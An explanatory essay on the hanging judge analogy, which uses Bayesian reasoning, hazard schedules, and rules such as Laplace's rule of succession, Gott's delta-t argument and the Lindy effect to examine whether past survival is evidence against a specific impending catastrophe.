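# The hanging judge analogy: what survival so far says about an imminent threat

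## The prisoner, the judge and the argument

The hanging judge analogy is an argument about how much past survival can show about a danger that has not yet struck. People use it when someone answers a warning of near-term human extinction by pointing out that humanity has always survived. They reply that a prisoner sentenced to death has also always survived, and will continue to until the day of his execution. The point is about evidence in general, so people can apply it to any predicted catastrophe, such as an asteroid, an engineered disease or advanced AI.

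In the story, on the first of the month, a judge notorious for hanging people sentences a prisoner to hang at noon on the thirtieth. The prisoner wakes up alive on the second, and again on the third, and notices that he has lived through every day so far, including the days since the sentence. He concludes that he will probably live through one more day. He repeats this reasoning each morning with one more day of evidence, so he is most confident on the morning of the thirtieth.

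From the second to the twenty-ninth, the prisoner makes twenty-eight forecasts, and all of them come true. But he could have made the same forecasts if he had fully believed the judge's sentence, since a man who will hang on the thirtieth will survive every day before it. He is wrong to treat those successes as a reason to doubt the hanging.

The prisoner's *survival record* is the fact that he has lasted this long. His death sentence is a *specific threat*, meaning a particular danger for which he has evidence apart from the survival record. He heard the judge pronounce the sentence, and he knows what happened to others the judge condemned. How much to trust such evidence is a large, separate question, but in this story the evidence is strong by assumption.

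### Older puzzles that resemble it

The analogy's closest precedent in philosophy is an example from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and at last wrings its neck. Russell used it to show that an expectation built on repetition alone can fail. Unlike the chicken, which had only its meals to go on, the prisoner also has the judge's word.

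Because of that difference, the prisoner doesn't face the general problem of induction, the question of what justifies anyone in reasoning from past cases to future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes a narrower question from John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1843 why a single instance sometimes settles a general claim while countless agreeing instances sometimes do little to support it. The entry uses the example of passengers on a bus. If one seated passenger is moving north, so are all the others, but if the first ten passengers were all born on prime-numbered days of the month, that is almost no evidence about the eleventh. Background knowledge about buses and birthdays explains the difference. The prisoner also knows how a dated sentence works, so he can trust induction as a general method and still see that his mornings are the wrong instances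 to count.

The unexpected hanging paradox is a more famous puzzle about a condemned prisoner. A judge announces that the hanging will take place at noon on some weekday of the following week, and that it will come as a surprise. The prisoner rules out Friday, since by Thursday afternoon he would see it coming. The same reasoning then rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday, so he concludes that he cannot be hanged. The hangman arrives on Wednesday and surprises him. The puzzle is whether a judge can truthfully tell a prisoner that his hanging will surprise him. In the hanging judge story, the date is public, nobody promises a surprise, and the prisoner reasons forwards from the mornings he has survived. The older puzzle is not about whether survival is evidence, and solving it would not help here.

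### How evidence changes a probability

Suppose a shop knows that one in ten of its kettles has a faulty thermostat. Before anyone tests a particular kettle, the probability that it is faulty is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This is the *prior*, the probability that a claim has before a given piece of evidence comes in. A faulty kettle fails to switch itself off half the time; a sound one fails to do so one time in twenty. An assistant boils the kettle and it does not switch off. That result is ten times as probable with a faulty kettle (50%) as with a sound one (5%), and this figure of ten is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the two:

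posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *posterior* is the probability after the evidence. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, so the kettle is now about 53% likely to be faulty. If it had switched off properly, the likelihood ratio would have been 50/95, a little more than half, and the probability would have dropped to about 5.5%.

Now suppose the kettle sits unplugged on a shelf for thirty days and never boils over. This was certain to happen whether the kettle was faulty or sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. Thirty thousand days on the shelf wouldn't change it either, because a faulty kettle behaves the same as a sound one when it is unplugged.

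A low posterior doesn't guarantee survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to human extinction, points out that extinction can occur even if people judged it unlikely, and so can survival. A single outcome seldom shows that the estimate was bad.

*Hazard* is the chance that the end comes in the next interval of time, given survival up to it. It can stay constant, as it does in the Dice Room, a thought experiment about human extinction. A madman kidnaps a group of people and rolls two dice. If both show one, he murders the whole group; otherwise he releases them, kidnaps ten times as many people and rolls again. Every group faces the same hazard, 1 in 36. *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory* discusses what a captive who does not know the round should believe about the chance of dying. The "proximate risk" answer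 is 1 in 36. The rival answer is the share of all captives who die, roughly nine in ten, because the last group is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined. The prisoner does not face this puzzle, because he knows which day it is.

If a hazard is constant, a long survival record is good evidence that it is low. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004%. Anything that has lasted a thousand years has therefore probably not faced a constant risk of 1% a year.

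But a hazard can also start late. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of ending humanity, so it treats that hazard as zero until the capability arrives and constant afterwards. Working back from forecasts of the total risk, it puts the hazard at 0.00016% a year for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and 0.02286% for specialists in the field, which is about 140 times higher. On the paper's assumption, surviving the years before the capability arrives doesn't favor either figure, because both groups would have expected no engineered extinction in those years. The prisoner's hazard is an extreme case of the same pattern. It is near zero for twenty-nine days and then jumps almost to certainty, but his rule of thumb treats it as constant.

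### The premises and the gap between them

With these terms the argument becomes short enough to number.

1. The sentence names a date, and nobody will hang the prisoner before it.
2. If the hangman is going to carry out the sentence, the prisoner will be alive on every morning up to that date.
3. If the hangman is not going to carry it out, the prisoner will likewise be alive on every morning up to that date.
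4. So his being alive on any of those mornings has a likelihood ratio of 1.
5. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged.
6. Therefore (a): survival before the date is no evidence about the execution.
7. Therefore (b): the prisoner can ignore his survival record when he judges the threat.

The steps down to (a) hold. The prisoner might die of a fever in the meantime, but the likelihood ratio stays at 1 as long as a fever is equally likely whether or not the hangman is coming.

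The step from (a) to (b) does not hold. Suppose the same judge had sentenced the same prisoner five times before, each time with a date, and no hangman came on any of those dates. The mornings before the sixth date are still uninformative, so (a) remains true. But the prisoner's survival record now includes five dates on which the threat could have struck and did not, and a warder who watched them pass would be foolish to ignore them. To reach (b), the argument needs the further premise that the record contains no occasion on which this threat, or one relevantly like it, could have struck and did not.

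The argument also requires the judge to name a date. A reader's comment on *predictable updating about ai risk* describes a traveller on a river who expects a waterfall somewhere ahead. Each mile without one should lower the traveller's belief a little, even if the waterfall lies at the very end and the evidence has been misleading for the whole journey. A prisoner whose judge had said only "some day this month" would be in the same position. Each morning without a hanging would be slightly more probable if the sentence was empty than if it was real, so premise 2 would fail, and (a) with it.

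The prior raises a less obvious difficulty. The essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, which is mostly about AI, comes close to (a) when it argues that another year without a catastrophe fits a model that predicts ruin about as well as a model that predicts safety. The likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, so the essay concludes that the prior settles almost everything. This is hard to reconcile with (b). If the quiet mornings don't change a belief, its original basis matters a great deal. A long survival record may be part of that basis, and (a) gives no reason to remove it.

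In some cases (b) is still nearly true. A commenter on that essay imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them through their telescopes. They know enough physics to work out what will happen, so the planet's clean record doesn't reassure them. The author accepts the example because the inhabitants understand the mechanism, even though the event would be the first of its kind. But the inhabitants can disregard their record because the telescopic evidence is overwhelming. If they had caught just one blurred glimpse of something that might be a meteor, the record would still matter a good deal.

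Some writers reach (b) by a different argument. According to the blog post *we live in the luckiest timeline*, survival gives "basically zero insight" into existential risk because people only ever find themselves in worlds that survived. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against this supposed observer bias. The hanging judge argument does not depend on it, because a warder whose own life is in no danger also learns nothing about the thirtieth from seeing the prisoner alive on the twelfth.

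### The reply it is aimed at

The reply is usually stated loosely. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 gives it to an imagined opponent, who lists old fears about books, coffee shops, textile machines and television and then says "the world has not only survived, it has thrived." The obvious answer to this version is that some other warnings came true.

A careful defender would start with background risk, the chance of destruction per unit of time from all the causes already at work during the survival record. Humanity has lasted for many thousands of years through plagues, eruptions, ice ages and wars. That would have been almost impossible if the background risk had been anywhere near 1% a year, so the risk must have been far lower. People are also hard to wipe out for physical reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that human populations are widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure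 to different degrees, and that a civilisation can collapse without the species going extinct. It concludes that anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct carries a substantial burden of proof.

The defender can add that people who cannot judge the danger for themselves can fall back on rules of thumb. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* admits to having no trusted model of how the danger would work and finds experts scattered across the whole range of opinion, so it relies on the rules that humanity is nothing special and that trends tend to continue. Together, these considerations give any new warning a low prior without making extinction impossible, and whoever issues the warning must produce evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to overcome that prior.

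This version does not rely on the uneventful mornings since the latest warning, so (a) does not refute it. But (a) does refute a cruder and fairly common reply, which counts each year that passes after a warning as evidence against the warning, even though the danger could not have arrived yet.

The careful version also has a weakness, because background risk by definition covers only the causes that were already at work. A reader of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog made a similar point about the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate how long humanity will last from one person's place in the order of all human births. The reader remarked that such sweeping estimates seem acceptable because they assume many possible causes of extinction, each with a small probability, but fit badly when someone builds one particular device that raises the probability from a small number to 50%.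 A thirty-year-old prisoner has survived about eleven thousand days, which is decent evidence about his risk from fevers, falls and bad food, but he spent almost none of those days under sentence.

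## What each day of survival shows before a scheduled execution

What a prisoner learns from surviving each day after sentencing depends on when the hangman could have come. Suppose three prisoners each start out 90% sure that their sentence is real, meaning that the authorities intend to carry it out. The remaining 10% is the chance that the sentence is empty and nobody will ever come. Only their execution schedules differ.

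- **Known date.** The hanging is at noon on the thirtieth day.
- **Unknown date.** The judge has secretly picked one of the next thirty days, each with the same chance, and the hanging is at noon on that day.
- **Daily lottery.** Every day at noon the jailer draws a ball from a bag of ten. If it is the one black ball, he hangs the prisoner; if not, he puts it back.

Leave aside fevers and accidents. A prisoner whose sentence is empty is then certain to be alive after k days, so the likelihood ratio is simply the chance that a prisoner with a real sentence would have lived that long. Call this chance S(k). Bayes' theorem gives

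belief after k days = 0.9 × S(k) / [0.9 × S(k) + 0.1]

where "belief" is the probability that the sentence is real. The danger of the next day follows from it:

next day's risk = belief after k days × chance of a hanging that day if the sentence is real

### Known date

Until noon on the thirtieth day, S(k) is 1, so belief is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, every morning. The next day's risk is zero for twenty-nine days and then 90%. Survival before the date is therefore no evidence about the execution, as claim (a) states.

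Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when they try to estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. They use cure models, which treat a group of patients as a mixture of people who will never relapse and people who eventually will. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the standard formula for the share of the whole group still free of relapse at time t:

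S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here p is the share of patients who are not cured, and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that an uncured patient has not relapsed by time t. When p is 0.9, the right-hand side is the denominator of the prisoner's formula.

To estimate the cured share, doctors have to follow the group past the latest time at which an uncured patient could still relapse. Until then, some of the patients who are well may be cured and others may be heading for a relapse, and they are "observationally indistinguishable". The tutorial's example is a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. In the full data, the curve of patients without a relapse or other setback flattens out, with no further events for over a year before the end. If the same data are cut off after one year, the curve is still falling. Unlike the prisoner, who can observe only himself, the doctors can learn when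 the dangerous period is from patients who relapse early.

The prisoner gets all his evidence at once, at noon on the thirtieth. Suppose a real sentence fails 1% of the time, because ropes break and governors issue late reprieves. If he is alive on the thirty-first, the likelihood ratio is 1/100, so his odds that the sentence was real fall from 9:1 to 9:100, or from 90% to about 8%. He is still in some danger, because that 8% includes the case in which the rope broke and the hangman may try again.

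That drop depends heavily on the 1%. If real sentences failed one time in ten, belief would fall only to 47%, and if they failed half the time, to 82%. The more confident a prediction is, the more it counts against the prediction when the date passes uneventfully. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a pundit who warns before every election that the winners will set up a dictatorship. Suppose a listener thinks the pundit is as likely to be right as a friend who sees practically no danger. If the pundit puts the risk at 90% per term, three terms without a dictatorship lower the listener's estimate of the danger from 45% to 0.09%. If she puts it at 2%, the listener still thinks after three such terms that she is almost as likely to be right as the friend.

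That is fair to the cautious pundit, who gave each term only a low probability. It also means a forecaster can protect herself by assigning a low enough probability to every date, but she then gives people much less reason to act before any particular one.

### Unknown date

If the hangman could have come on any of the thirty days, a prisoner with a real sentence has a chance of 1 − k/30 of being alive after k days, so

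belief after k days = 0.9 × (1 − k/30) / [0.9 × (1 − k/30) + 0.1]

The formula is easier to see with a hundred tickets in a drum. Each of the thirty dates is on three of them, which makes ninety, and the other ten are blank. The judge has already drawn one ticket, and a blank means that the sentence is empty. Every noon without a hanging rules out three tickets. After k days 100 − 3k tickets are still possible, and 90 − 3k of them carry a date:

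belief after k days = (90 − 3k) / (100 − 3k)

next day's risk = 3 / (100 − 3k)

After fifteen days, 45 of the 55 remaining tickets carry a date, so belief in the sentence is down to 82%. Three tickets carry the next day's date, so the next day's risk is 5.5%, up from 3% at the start. After twenty-nine days, three dated tickets and the ten blanks remain. Only one date is left, so belief in the sentence and the next day's risk are both 23%.

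Arbital's *Belief revision as probability elimination* applies the same procedure to a search for socks that may or may not be in a dresser. It rules out the drawers already searched, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to 100%. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* derives formulas of the same form for an eight-drawer desk that has an 80% chance of holding a lost document. After n empty drawers, the chance that the document is in the desk falls to (8 − n)/(10 − n), while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises to 1/(10 − n).

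With each day he survives, the prisoner grows more confident that the sentence is empty, but he also has more to fear from the next noon. This sounds contradictory because "the danger" can mean two different chances. The chance that he will be hanged at all shrinks because fewer dates are left for the hanging to fall on. The chance that he will be hanged the next day grows because there are always three tickets for that day, and they make up a larger share of the drum as other tickets are removed. In the general formula, his belief that the sentence is real falls from 90% to 23% over the twenty-nine days, but the chance of a hanging the next day if the sentence is real rises from one in thirty to certainty. The rise is proportionally larger, so the overall chance of a hanging the next day goes up.

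*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting bottles of fruit flies to sleep with ether to examine them, and an interruption would give the flies time to wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought the call was less likely to come at all, but he was also more nervous about starting another bottle. He was right on both counts, and each judgement mattered for a different decision, as it does for the prisoner. After twenty-nine days the prisoner has a 77% chance of living on, so it makes sense to think about next year, but if he has a letter to write to his family, he should not leave it until the afternoon.

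On the day of the sentence, each of the prisoner's dates has the same 3% chance of being the day he is hanged, though the rising risk can make the later dates seem more dangerous from the outset. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with an example from a Graham Greene novel, in which a rich host invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. Five crackers contain large cheques and the sixth contains a bomb, unless the bomb is a hoax. One guest pushes to the front because, she says, the odds will never be as good again. But if the chance of a bomb is one half, every place in the queue carries the same 1/12 risk beforehand. The last guest faces worse odds if her turn comes, but it may not come, because someone before her may have found the bomb.

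The prisoner should not lower his belief to 82% in advance just because he will be 82% sure of the sentence if he is alive after fifteen days, since he may not be alive then. A warder who watches the case has a 45% chance of seeing a hanging in the first fifteen days, which would make him certain that the sentence was real, and a 55% chance of seeing none, which would leave him 82% sure. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 90%, the same as his belief at the start. Whether the prisoner may reason like the warder, when he could never observe his own hanging, is a separate dispute.

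Few people find the right pattern unaided. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about a letter that might be in a desk and a late bus that might have stopped running. Thirty-five saw that the overall chance of success falls as the search or wait goes on, 27 saw that the chance of success at the next step rises, and only 12 saw both. None worked out a correct set of figures. In two thirds of the answers, the student kept one probability fixed. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10% no matter how many they had already opened.

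Both errors are understandable, because each would be correct on some other schedule. The prisoner with a known date should keep the same overall belief, and a prisoner in the daily lottery who has no doubt that the sentence is real should expect the same risk each day. The students had studied coin tosses and lotteries in class, and some carried over the lesson that past results do not matter. Adding two locked drawers to the desk, to represent the other places the letter might be, let a third of a new group of 54 work out the answer. But none of the 54 could then solve the equivalent problem about the bus, and neither could any of 109 students in a later survey. The prisoner's problem is also about waiting, so his mistake is a common one.

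If the prisoner has no doubt that he will be hanged, he remains certain of it each day he survives, while the next day's risk rises, eventually to 100%. All hundred tickets carry a date and none are blank, so each noon rules some out but leaves only dated ones. Sherlock Holmes reasons this way in a story that Falk and colleagues cite. He is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each bust that breaks without revealing it raises the chance that the next one contains it. He smashes the last bust himself and finds the pearl.

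*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* relies on cases of this kind. In one, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, laughs at the doctor and dies at 1,000 mg. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so the safe doses were no reason to doubt that a lethal one existed, and each brought the patient closer to it. The essay warns against extending this reasoning to dangers that may never arrive, such as the dictatorship a pundit predicts. A death sentence that may have no execution date falls between the two. The prisoner can treat each noon he survives as bringing the date closer, but he must also count it as some evidence that there is no date.

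### Daily lottery

In the lottery a prisoner with a real sentence has a 90% chance of surviving each draw, so his chance of surviving k draws is 0.9^k:

belief after k days = 0.9 × 0.9^k / [0.9 × 0.9^k + 0.1]

next day's risk = 0.1 × belief after k days

The risk on the first day is 9%. After twenty-two days, the prisoner's belief that the bag contains a black ball has fallen to 47%, and the next day's risk to 4.7%. The two figures fall together here because the bag is the same every day. If it contains a black ball, the chance of drawing it tomorrow is one in ten however many white balls came before, so survival changes only the prisoner's belief that the black ball is there.

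Falk and colleagues get the same result for a man who comes home drunk and may have the wrong bunch of keys. A sober man sets aside each key that fails, so his chance with the next key rises. The drunk loses track and may try the same key again, so each failure lowers both the chance that he has the right bunch and the chance that his next try will work. Of the three schedules, this is the only one on which the prisoner is right to feel safer about tomorrow each morning.

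How quickly the prisoner should feel safer depends on how large the daily risk would be if the sentence were real. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines even odds between two theories about Russia's president. Under the first, each new type of weapon the West sends to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a nuclear attack; under the second, it carries none. Three deliveries without an attack lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026) gives a bus puzzle at the other extreme. Buses arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, and there is a 1% chance that the drivers are on strike. A passenger waits an hour without seeing a bus. That would happen only about 0.25% of the time if the buses were running, so the chance of a strike rises from 1% to roughly 80%, and the passenger should expect to wait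 another 696 minutes. The hour without a bus is much stronger evidence than the three deliveries without an attack, because a running bus would almost certainly have come within the hour, while three deliveries would probably pass without an attack even if the first theory were true.

A recurring risk can also have an end date. In a comment on *predictable updating about ai risk*, a reader supposes a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year until 2050 and none afterwards, and points out that anyone who holds this view should expect to become less worried each year.

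### The schedules compared

The table gives the prisoner's belief that the sentence is real, followed by the next day's risk. It leaves out botched hangings.

| Days survived | Known date | Unknown date | Daily lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90%, 0% | 90%, 3% | 90%, 9% |
| 15 | 90%, 0% | 82%, 5.5% | 65%, 6.5% |
| 22 | 90%, 0% | 71%, 8.8% | 47%, 4.7% |
| 29 | 90%, 90% | 23%, 23% | 30%, 3% |

Claim (a) is exactly true only in the known-date column, because the likelihood ratio, S(k), equals 1 only if the threat had no chance of striking in the first k days. It is nearly true if the chance was tiny. If there had been a 1% risk that the hangman would come early, surviving until the thirtieth would lower belief in the threat from 90% to 89.9%. But the claim fails badly for the prisoner with an unknown date.

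The strength of the evidence from a prisoner's survival depends on how much danger a real sentence would already have put him through, and the number of days matters only as a guide to that. Suppose that a real sentence leaves a 1% chance of surviving the month because the rope might break, whether the execution date is known or unknown. If the prisoner is alive at the end of the month, the probability that the sentence was real is 8% in both cases, because the total danger is the same whether it all falls at noon on one day or is spread over thirty.

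The schedule matters just as much for forecasting. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticises people who take an expert's probability of nuclear war in the next twelve months and extend it over a century as if the risk were constant, like a coin's. The same mistake would make a prisoner in the lottery overestimate his risk and a prisoner with an unknown date underestimate it. In the lottery, the first day's risk is 9%, and a constant 9% would give a 94% chance of death within thirty days. The true figure is 86%, because part of the uncertainty is about whether the bag contains a black ball at all, and repeated draws don't change whether it does. With an unknown date, the first day's risk is 3%, and a constant 3% would give a 60% chance of death over the same period, but the true figure is 90%.

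### When the prisoner does not know the schedule

Most real threats come without a schedule. Suppose the prisoner is still 90% sure that the sentence is real but doesn't know which of the three schedules the judge is using, so he divides the 90% equally among them. He gives 30% to the known date (the judge has fixed the thirtieth but hasn't told him), 30% to a date picked at random, 30% to the lottery and the remaining 10% to an empty sentence.

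After fifteen days, the fixed date, the thirtieth day, still has all thirty of its chances. The random date has fifteen left, the lottery has about six, and the empty sentence still has ten. Belief in the sentence has fallen only to 84%, and the next day's risk has fallen from 4% at the start to 2.6%, so the prisoner might well think that things are improving. After twenty-nine days, the fixed date still has thirty chances and the empty sentence ten, but the random date has one left and the lottery about one and a half. Belief in the sentence is still 76%, and the next day's risk has risen to 73%.

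His survival was mostly evidence about timing. It was strong evidence against the schedules on which he would probably be dead already, but no evidence against the one on which nothing was due to happen yet. Rules of thumb such as Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of the next event from the run of earlier ones, miss this because they in effect assume something like the lottery from the start.

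The result also depends on the fixed date's starting weight. If the prisoner had given it 3% instead of 30%, and split the rest of the 90% equally between the random date and the lottery, he would reach the last morning with a 39% belief that the sentence is real and a 28% risk of being hanged that day. Surviving the first twenty-nine days can't show him which starting weight was right, because he would survive them both under a judge who always waits until the thirtieth and under one who passes empty sentences. He would have to find out how this judge has dealt with other prisoners.

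## Rules that predict future survival from past survival

The prisoner expects to see tomorrow because he has seen every day so far. Mathematicians and scientists have developed credible versions of this reasoning, which predict future survival from the length of past survival. The best known are Laplace's rule of succession, Gott's delta-t argument and the Lindy effect. They give sensible answers when their assumptions hold, but a death sentence with a set date breaks those assumptions.

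### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate how likely a long unbroken run is to end, such as the run of days on which the sun has risen. As Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*, the obvious method is to divide past failures by past trials, but that gives a chance of exactly zero, which is too confident. Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and all n draws so far have been white. Before the first draw, Laplace treated every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. Each white ball then counts against the urns with many black balls, which would probably have produced a black one by now. The result is

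chance of failure next time = 1 / (n + 2)

The n + 2 comes from counting gaps on a line. A mark at a random place on the line represents the share of black balls. Each draw is a point dropped at random on the line, and the ball is black if the point lands to the left of the mark. If the mark is 30% of the way from the left end, each draw has a 30% chance of being black. After n white draws, n points lie to the right of the mark. Together with the mark, they divide the line into n + 2 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any gap, and only one gap is to the left of the mark, so the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2).

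A prisoner who has just turned forty has lived 14,610 days, so Laplace's rule puts his chance of dying the next day at 1 in 14,612. Suppose he is to hang the next day and, like the prisoners in the last section, is 90% sure that his sentence is real. His risk is then roughly 13,000 times what the rule gives. The rule's estimate also fell as the hanging got closer, from 1 in 14,583 twenty-nine days earlier.

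Laplace's urn is a version of the daily lottery in which nobody knows how many black balls there are. The rule assumes that the mix stays the same from one draw to the next and that the forecaster knows only the run of white balls. Its starting assumption about the mix is also odd, because it gives a newborn baby an even chance of dying on its first day, or a 96% chance if the forecaster counts in hours instead of days. By the time the prisoner is forty, counting in hours gives practically the same risk for the next day as counting in days. A long record can make up for a poor initial guess about the mix, but it doesn't make the forecast reliable if the mix changes.

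Russell's chicken shows what happens when the assumption of a constant urn fails without warning. After being fed for a hundred days, the chicken could use Laplace's rule to put the chance of a bad morning at 1 in 102. That would be its lowest estimate so far, yet the farmer might wring its neck that day. Russell remarks that the chicken needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". One such view is that farmers feed chickens until they are big enough to eat. This pattern is just as uniform, but it repeats from one chicken to the next, and one chicken's feedings are only part of it. A hen that had seen earlier flocks disappear could have inferred the pattern.

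### Gott's delta-t argument

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw no reason to assume he had come at a special time, so he gave himself an even chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's existence. A quarter of the way through its existence, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and three quarters of the way through, it would be a third as long. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down twenty years later, and he published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

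The published version usually aims for 95% confidence. If now is a random moment in a thing's lifetime, there is a 95% chance that the fraction already over lies between 1/40 and 39/40. In the first case the future is 39 times the past, and in the second it is 1/39 of the past, so

past / 39 < future < 39 × past

By the same reasoning, the chance that something will last at least another Y times its present age is 1 / (1 + Y). If Y is 1, there is an even chance that it will at least double its present age.

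The Copernican principle is the idea, borrowed from astronomy, that observers should not assume they are in a special place. Gott (1993) argues that special places are by definition rare, so any given observer is probably in an ordinary one. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), he applies the formula to *Homo sapiens*, which he takes to be 200,000 years old, and predicts that the species will last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. On this reasoning, the chance of extinction in the next century is about 1 in 2,000.

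The forecast depends heavily on the unit of measurement and the starting point. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, says that the argument should count births instead of years, because most human lives have fallen late in our history as the population has grown. With about 60 billion births so far, the 95% range is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for eighty years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the range would run from about ten years to about 15,600. The starting point also changes the prisoner's forecast, which ranges from one year to 1,560 years if measured from his birth, but from eighteen hours to about three years if measured from his sentencing twenty-nine days ago.

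Gott tested the 95% range on the 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day his paper came out. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their predicted ranges. Of 313 world leaders in power on the same day, about 94% left office within theirs. These are fair tests of whether the formula is right 95% of the time across a mixed group, but they don't show that it gives good odds for a member we know more about.

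In his 2007 paper, Gott says he would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin and so are not there at a random moment. The same objection applies to someone invited to witness a hanging, who has come to see a life end.

*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Monton and Kierland, 2006) gives two separate reasons for the wedding exception. In its example, every geyser in a park shoots either for an hour or for many years, and the visitors do not know which. A tour bus brings visitors to see a geyser start. A few minutes later it is still shooting, but they learn nothing from this about how long geysers last, since they would have seen the same thing either way. If they had instead driven past by chance and found a geyser that had been shooting for only a few minutes, that would have been evidence that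 geysers are short-lived, because a random visitor would rarely catch a long-lived one so early.

The other reason applies even to a stranger who comes across a newly married couple by accident. The delta-t formula would give a one-minute-old marriage an even chance of ending within the next minute. The stranger can reject this because he knows roughly how long marriages last. Both reasons apply to the prisoner. He would have woken each morning before the date whether or not the hangman was coming, and he knows how long people with dated sentences usually live.

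### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some kinds of things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers that mentions Lindy's Deli. In the best-known version, by the essayist Nassim Taleb, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty. Taleb links the effect to things that grow stronger under stress, but Ord shows that it can arise even without such strengthening.

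Suppose a country builds equal numbers of two kinds of bridge that look alike. Sturdy bridges have a 1% chance of collapsing each year and flimsy ones have a 10% chance, so a new bridge of unknown type has a 5.5% chance of collapsing in its first year. After thirty years, 74% of the sturdy bridges are still standing, but only 4% of the flimsy ones are. A bridge that has lasted that long is therefore about 95% likely to be sturdy, and its risk for the next year is about 1.5%. People have good reason to feel safer on an old bridge than on a new one, even though no bridge has become safer with age.

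Ord works this out for a constant hazard that could be anywhere between zero and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. For a known hazard k, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible values of k gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When t is large, this is very nearly 1/(Kt), which halves whenever t doubles, so something that has lasted a long time has about an even chance of lasting as long again. The delta-t argument and Laplace's urn give the same answer. In the urn, a run of n white balls has about an even chance of continuing for another n draws.

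More surprisingly, the effect can hold even when the hazard rises with age. Suppose a thing's hazard grows in proportion to its age, but nobody knows how steeply. In the long run, the average chance of survival then falls as 1/t². Such a thing has an even chance of lasting about 41 more years at age 100, and about 83 more at age 200. It becomes more fragile every year, but its survival is also evidence that its hazard rises slowly, and that evidence lengthens its predicted remaining life more than aging shortens it.

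If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age, the Lindy effect disappears. It also fades if the hazard is certain to be above some minimum, because that limits how robust a survivor can turn out to be. Good data on similar cases can also make it irrelevant. Ord notes that a life table compiled from millions of deaths gives such a precise estimate of human mortality that one more person's survival barely changes it. Laplace's rule gives a man of forty a 2.4% chance of dying within a year, which is several times the rate for his age in a rich country, so the table is a better guide for him. Nobody has such a table for species like ours, so humanity's own record carries more weight.

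Ord also shows why a Lindy forecast can be balanced overall and still be badly wrong. Suppose a man guesses every day that he will live as long again as he already has. Whenever he dies, his guesses will have been too low in the first half of his life and too high in the second. If the prisoner is hanged at forty, his guesses were too high by a growing amount after he turned twenty, and on the last morning he was wrong by forty years.

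### What the critics say is missing

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that the delta-t argument leaves out whatever people already know about how long a thing is likely to last. He starts with a prior for its total lifetime. Once he learns its present age, he rules out the lifetimes that are too short and scales up the rest, just as the prisoner with an unknown date does with the tickets in his drum. In symbols,

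probability of total lifetime T, given age t = w(T) / Q(t), for any T longer than t

Here w(T) is the prior probability of a lifetime T, and Q(t) is the prior probability of lasting at least until t. The prior w determines whether a long past makes a long future likely.

Caves shows that the observer's arrival at a random moment makes no difference once the age is known. Suppose half of all new shops close after exactly one year and the other half after exactly ten. A person who walks down a street at a random time is ten times as likely to find a given ten-year shop open as a given one-year shop. If she then learns that an open shop is in its first year, that favours the one-year kind by a factor of ten, because a ten-year shop spends only a tenth of its life in its first year. The two factors cancel, so the odds are even again. The delta-t argument includes only the second factor.

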